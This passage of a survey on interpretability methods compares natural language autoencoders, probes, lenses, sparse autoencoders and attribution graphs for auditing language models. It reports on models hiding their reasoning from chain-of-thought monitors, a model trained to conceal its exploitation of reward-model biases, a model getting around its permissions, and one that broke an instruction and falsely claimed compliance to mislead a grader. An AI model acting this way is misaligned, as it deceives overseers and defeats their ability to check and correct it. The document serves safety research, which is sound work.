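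The objection seems strongest for the transcript comparison and the rewritten prompts, because both change many things at once. It is somewhat weaker for the steering, because the prompts used to derive the vector differed only in the statement about testing. But the vector could still represent the topic of testing without representing any belief that a test is under way, and a verbalizer would probably mention the topic.

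Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that when training rewards descriptions for how well a state can be reconstructed from them, a description can score well even if part of it is false. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words *identifies* the state, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The part about bad news *characterises* the state by saying what it does. If someone deleted this second part, or replaced it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would depend only on how the edit changed the reconstructed vector, not on whether the description was true. Intervening on the state could distinguish the true account from the false one, because they predict different effects.

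Researchers who use NLAs usually answer that descriptions only suggest hypotheses, which other methods must confirm. Šekrst and Geld reply that this confirmation is available where it is least needed. Other methods can check a description of a rhyme, but there may be no independent way to check a description of a hidden goal or strategic deception in a production model.

Experiments support the claim that identifying an activation is much easier than describing it correctly. Chalnev's descriptions nearly always led back to the right activation, even when they got details wrong, such as replacing Alice's apples with Sarah's marbles. The reconstructor in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, easily matched descriptions to conversations but could hardly distinguish the original descriptions from copies with one false claim. One copy changed only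 the topic of the conversation, from trademark compliance to copyright. Such copies could still be matched to the right activation among 40 about 95% of the time, as often as the originals.

The geometry explains why. The reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved the output by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is

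$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

The false word therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average increase in the experiment. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, and the description of a different conversation added 23.86. Paraphrasing affected the reconstruction more than introducing a false claim with little change in wording.

A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor doesn't seem to be the cause. When an outside model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards the activation for another conversation. The study tested a single NLA, and it covered only those claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Claims about what the model plans or intends might be easier or harder to tell apart.

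The steering experiments show, as reconstruction can't, that at the position tested the model uses roughly the kind of information the description named. When the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the rhyme, or the edit from "reward" to "penalty" changes the number, the evidence comes from the model's own output, which neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor learned from in training. The experiments don't show that the rest of the same description, including the white jacket, is accurate, or that untested descriptions are.

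Šekrst and Geld propose making the procedure a routine check. A researcher would edit one claim about what a state does, then rebuild the activation from both the original and the edited description. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the activation changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour matches the claim. The check would need few resources once the NLA exists. However, single edits often change the rebuilt activation very little, and the steering formula scales even a tiny difference up to full length, which also amplifies any quirks of the reconstructor. The check would therefore need random vectors and edits that shouldn't matter as controls.

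### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A description that explains why a model did something should also help people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test this on behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the model.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake, since Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 responses when they were called `a` and `b` instead.

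CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

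Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects and do not treat the explanations as correct. They turn the effects into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

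Another agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. These are the AUC scores over 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predicting agent:

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
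| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE features with labels | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and with more or fewer tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

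The tools affected the agent's answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Two cases show how the descriptions could help or mislead. In the first, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the agent had to predict whether Gemma would give the same explanation if the code appeared without its surroundings. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surroundings, so the agent correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association between the code and compiler optimisation. In the second, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the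 default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would not change the name Gemma filled in.

The descriptions usually lacked the link between cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues found the causal relationship stated in the NLA's output for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions for every token, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what could already be inferred from the transcript.

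One possible reason is that a single activation doesn't contain the answer. An activation can encode "the parameters are called max and min" and "the range ends at 9" without encoding that one led to the other. Bazzani and Mossing suggest the same explanation for their test of whether a misleading hint had caused an error. The activation may also contain the information in a form that current tools miss. The NLA for Gemma is one of those whose checkable claims about the text were mostly unsupported, so a more accurate NLA might do better.

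Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved a lot. But Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour no better than a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen. If Qwen's internals gave it an advantage in explaining its own behaviour, the advantage didn't show up after this training.

The test covers only behaviour with a simple cause that someone can isolate by editing the prompt, where tools for reading activations are least needed. The agents could not steer the target or edit its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. The result also doesn't show that the descriptions were false, because a description can be true of an activation without helping to predict the effect of an edit.

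A further experiment raises doubts about how much the NLA contributed to Anthropic's own case studies. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, including the planned rhyme and the replies in Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test may have been somewhat too easy, because people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and researchers had already published the finding that another Claude model plans rhymes. Still, thinking of the right hypothesis may often be easier than confirming it.

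This matters for the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In a summary of the study for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss findings in which a model got around its permissions and a tool indicated that the model saw this as legitimate. Such a finding is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the act as illegitimate, which the tool's output doesn't test. They advise treating causal claims based on such tools as no more than suggestive, and recommend that case studies separate what only the tool revealed from what a reader could conclude using the transcript alone.

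## How language-model descriptions compare with probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

In the CHIVE experiments, agents predicted a model's behaviour as well from the transcript alone as with any tool for reading activations. A transcript takes no extra work to produce, and it often includes the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Any method that describes activations therefore has to offer something that reading the transcript does not.

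### Reading the model's reasoning, or asking it

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They warned that such checks miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use them might be fragile. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

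The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the best result was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, auditors have more reason to look at activations.

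An auditor can also ask the model directly, for example whether the preceding conversation was a test. The answer may not match the written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

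The model's answers afterwards don't settle the matter either, because the question may lead it to weigh clues it hadn't considered while working, and it may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that both problems are smaller for NLAs, because the verbalizer receives only one activation and is trained to describe it fully. They call the first part of this claim speculative. The PersonaQA results are a reason for doubt, since those verbalizers readily inferred a person's country from little more than a name.

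### Linear probes

A *linear probe* takes an activation $h$ and returns one number, $w \cdot h + b$, which is high if the activation has a chosen property. Researchers find the direction $w$ by collecting activations from examples with and without the property and, in the simplest method, taking the difference between the two averages. For example, Donnelly and colleagues tested probes built from pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator.

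A probe outputs only a score, so it can't add invented details such as a quotation or a white jacket. But training one requires labelled examples of the property it should detect, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. The probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the property. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' benchmarks, each prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicts almost perfectly whether their model will treat the prompt as a test (AUC 0.973), so a probe could score very well there by detecting only that word.

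### From the logit lens to ranked concepts

The *logit lens* applies the model's last step, the unembedding, directly to an activation from a middle layer, as VocabProj does to a feature's direction. The output is a ranked list of tokens. The lists from early layers are usually meaningless because the method assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $l$, they measure how a small change to the activation at position $t$ affects the final activation at that position and later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

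$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big), \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The matrix $J_l$ stands in for all the remaining layers, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for each token. The top-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, these words included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, they included "reward" and "bias".

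A list of single words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader, who might take "bias" to mean prejudice or a statistical error. The lens also breaks up longer expressions, so an activation that encodes a black hole may produce only "black". A variant called Template Lens ranks whole expressions from a list researchers choose in advance, so it cannot return a concept they left out.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, build a new list of candidates for each text. Their *Concept Lens* works in two stages:

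1. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete each one after reading the source text. This might produce "black hole" and "black coffee".
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations on the sentence about Paris, minus their usual average, give a vector for the concept. The system ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the original activation.

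The researchers tested the method on sentences that a model can complete only by first working out an unstated concept. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model has to work out "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". Averaged over five models, the unstated concept reached the top ten in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6% of sentences with the Jacobian lens, 54.5% with another lens and 21.7% with Template Lens. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80% and 99%, so most failures occur because the first stage leaves that concept out.

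The first stage can also draw on the text instead of the activation. Given the source text and the correct first token, the models completed the whole concept 89.9% of the time. The second stage guards against this by comparing each candidate with the activation, regardless of how likely the model was to propose it. In a causal test, replacing one concept's vector with another's shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. A free-text description from a verbalizer has no such check built in.

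### SAE features and attribution graphs

The active features listed by an SAE have no stated meaning until they are labeled, and the labels can be wrong. The SAE may also have no feature for the concept an auditor needs.

Some features can be read without an explainer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each feature's weights with the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it recognises or promotes. By their hand-set cutoffs, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. They then switched off some features of this kind in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of pairs, this changed the score of the feature's main token more than switching off a comparable feature without a coherent group did. For these features, the words describe a real effect on the output. The method gives no readable meaning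 for the others, some of which may be useful to the model without corresponding to any word.

An *attribution graph* estimates how features combined to produce one particular output. It is a diagram of the features active on a prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each contributed to later features and to the answer. Calculating these contributions by switching off every feature in turn would be slow, so researchers estimate them from gradients. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, and $F$ is the log-probability of the answer, then removing the feature changes $F$ by about

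$$-z_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla F .$$

Suppose a feature has strength 6 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the gradient is $(0.05, -0.1)$. The dot product is $-0.05$, so removing the feature should raise the log-probability by about 0.3.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested such estimates by removing single features from several models. When removal changed the probability of the answer, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes did so in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance, probably because they read only the last token and predict no change when a feature is active elsewhere. The comparison shows that a feature's correlation with an answer reveals little about its effect on that answer.

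Gradient estimates are most reliable for small changes. An attribution graph inherits any gaps or bad labels in its sparse autoencoder. Each graph explains a single output, and reading one requires training.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Must the researcher know what to look for? | Can an answer be scored? | How false content enters | Cost per token | Is the result causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
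| Reading the reasoning | No | Only where the truth is known | The model omits or misstates something | None beyond reading | No |
| Asking the model | Yes | Only where the truth is known | Dishonesty, or inferences made after the question | A short answer | No |
| Linear probe | Yes, with labelled examples | Yes, on new examples | The probe learns a cue that accompanies the property | Tiny | Only if steering confirms it |
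| Logit or Jacobian lens | No | Where the expected word is known | The reader misinterprets single words | Small | The Jacobian lens estimates average effects |
| Concept Lens | No | Where the expected concept is known | A wrong candidate wins because the right one is missing | Moderate, for writing and testing candidates | Only if swapping concepts confirms it |
| Unlabelled SAE features | No | For reconstruction, not meaning | Someone adds a wrong label | Small | Only if switching features off confirms it |
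| Attribution graph | No, but it needs a specific output to explain | By intervening on the features | Wrong labels and approximation errors | High, for each output | Estimated, and open to testing |
| Activation oracle | Yes, enough to ask a question | Only where the truth is known | The oracle guesses from the question | A short answer | No |
| NLA | No | For reconstruction, not truth | Invented details barely affect the reconstruction | About 500 written tokens | Only if editing and steering confirm it |

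The methods differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they need. For a target with 8 billion parameters, activations of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per activation. The Jacobian lens needs about half a billion, or roughly 7% of what the target uses to process a token. An NLA's verbalizer is a full copy of the target and writes about 500 tokens, so describing one activation takes about 500 times as much computation as the target uses to process a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that probes and SAEs might scale to every token of a training run, but that NLAs can't.

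The methods can also miss different things. Probes and SAEs detect information along directions, while a verbalizer may be able to read information stored in more complicated ways. But a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to name even when other techniques can detect it. NLAs also can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model is using, which are closer to what attribution graphs are meant to show.

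### Where simpler tools do as well

Donnelly and colleagues tested how well three of these methods could predict, from earlier activations, whether their model would mark a suspected test with "§". The best version of the Jacobian lens had a median AUC of 0.717 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.661 for the best probe and 0.632 for the best activation oracle.

This ranking is uncertain because the researchers picked the best of 22 lens readouts and ten probes after seeing the results. Another readout from the same lens scored only 0.531 at the same position. On one benchmark, all three methods were close to chance, and Donnelly and colleagues consider none of them reliable. Still, the oracle showed no advantage that would justify its extra training and cost. Similarly, for models fine-tuned on risky financial advice and other narrow subjects, a method with no trained verbalizer outperformed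 both an oracle and an NLA.

A probe isn't always better, however, and the one tried on PersonaQA also did poorly. A probe seems the sensible place to start when a researcher knows the property and has labelled examples. The case for free-text descriptions is strongest when nobody knows what to look for.

### An auditing contest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested that case with a model trained to hide its motives. Marks and colleagues had trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which developers often use in place of human judges to score another model's answers during training. It first learned from made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught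 the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It had to identify the root cause of the odd behaviour and list as many resulting behaviours as it could. The agent had different combinations of tools in different runs, including conversation with the model, an NLA, an SAE and a search of the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text, without the made-up documents.

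Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training documents about the biases, or showing internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rules until Opus's grades matched theirs, and then applied those rules unchanged to every run.

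| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, which includes the made-up documents | No gain, as search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Wins rose | No reliable gain |

The win rates in the first row come from Anthropic's announcement. In a typical win without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, ran the NLA on the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. In an earlier version of the contest, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, so the SAE's poor result here applies to SAEs trained on general text.

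Search worked best when the agent had less data. When it had data from only the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was close to a distraction. When it had data from all stages, it assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

The NLA helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found. Even so, at least 85% of audits with an NLA and no training data failed. If ten such audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which report was right.

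The set-up also gave the NLA advantages it might not have in an ordinary audit. The researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from the usual layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor without that earlier work could easily have chosen the wrong layer. The grading rules also included a new clause that credited evidence from the model's internals, the kind an NLA supplies. The clause seems fair, since the earlier rules gave such evidence too little credit, but the size of the gain depends on it.

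The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. It might have read only "chocolate recipe" from an activation and added the link to reward models from its own training. The description would still help an auditor discover what the target had learned, but it would be poor evidence that the target was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe would help to show whether the link came from the activations or the verbalizer.

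### Findings from real audits

During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to suggest explanations, then checked them by other means. In the clearest case, an early version of the model, which sometimes answered English messages in another language, replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

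They then looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, which would teach the model to guess the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

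Finding those examples is strong support because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right. Retraining without them would test more directly whether they caused the problem. It is less certain that the NLA was necessary, since the older Claude models that Karvonen and colleagues tested often guessed the cause without it.

In the rigged calculator case, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out its answer, 491, before calling the tool and later relied on that instead of the tool's 492. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph confirms where the number came from, but the researchers' further conclusion that the model wasn't planning to deceive rests on the descriptions alone.

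The researchers sometimes used the NLA to investigate a hypothesis they already had. For example, Opus 4.6 occasionally kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, when its own written calculations gave 24, and they suspected that it had memorised problems with incorrect answers.

Other findings are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had instructions to write a program without macros (shortcuts that generate code). It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. The descriptions indicated that the model saw this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but its written output never mentioned a grader. The researchers' follow-up tested a different model, Opus 4.6, on a different task, in which it gave even numbers for a reward, so it can't show what Mythos Preview was representing when it added the false line.
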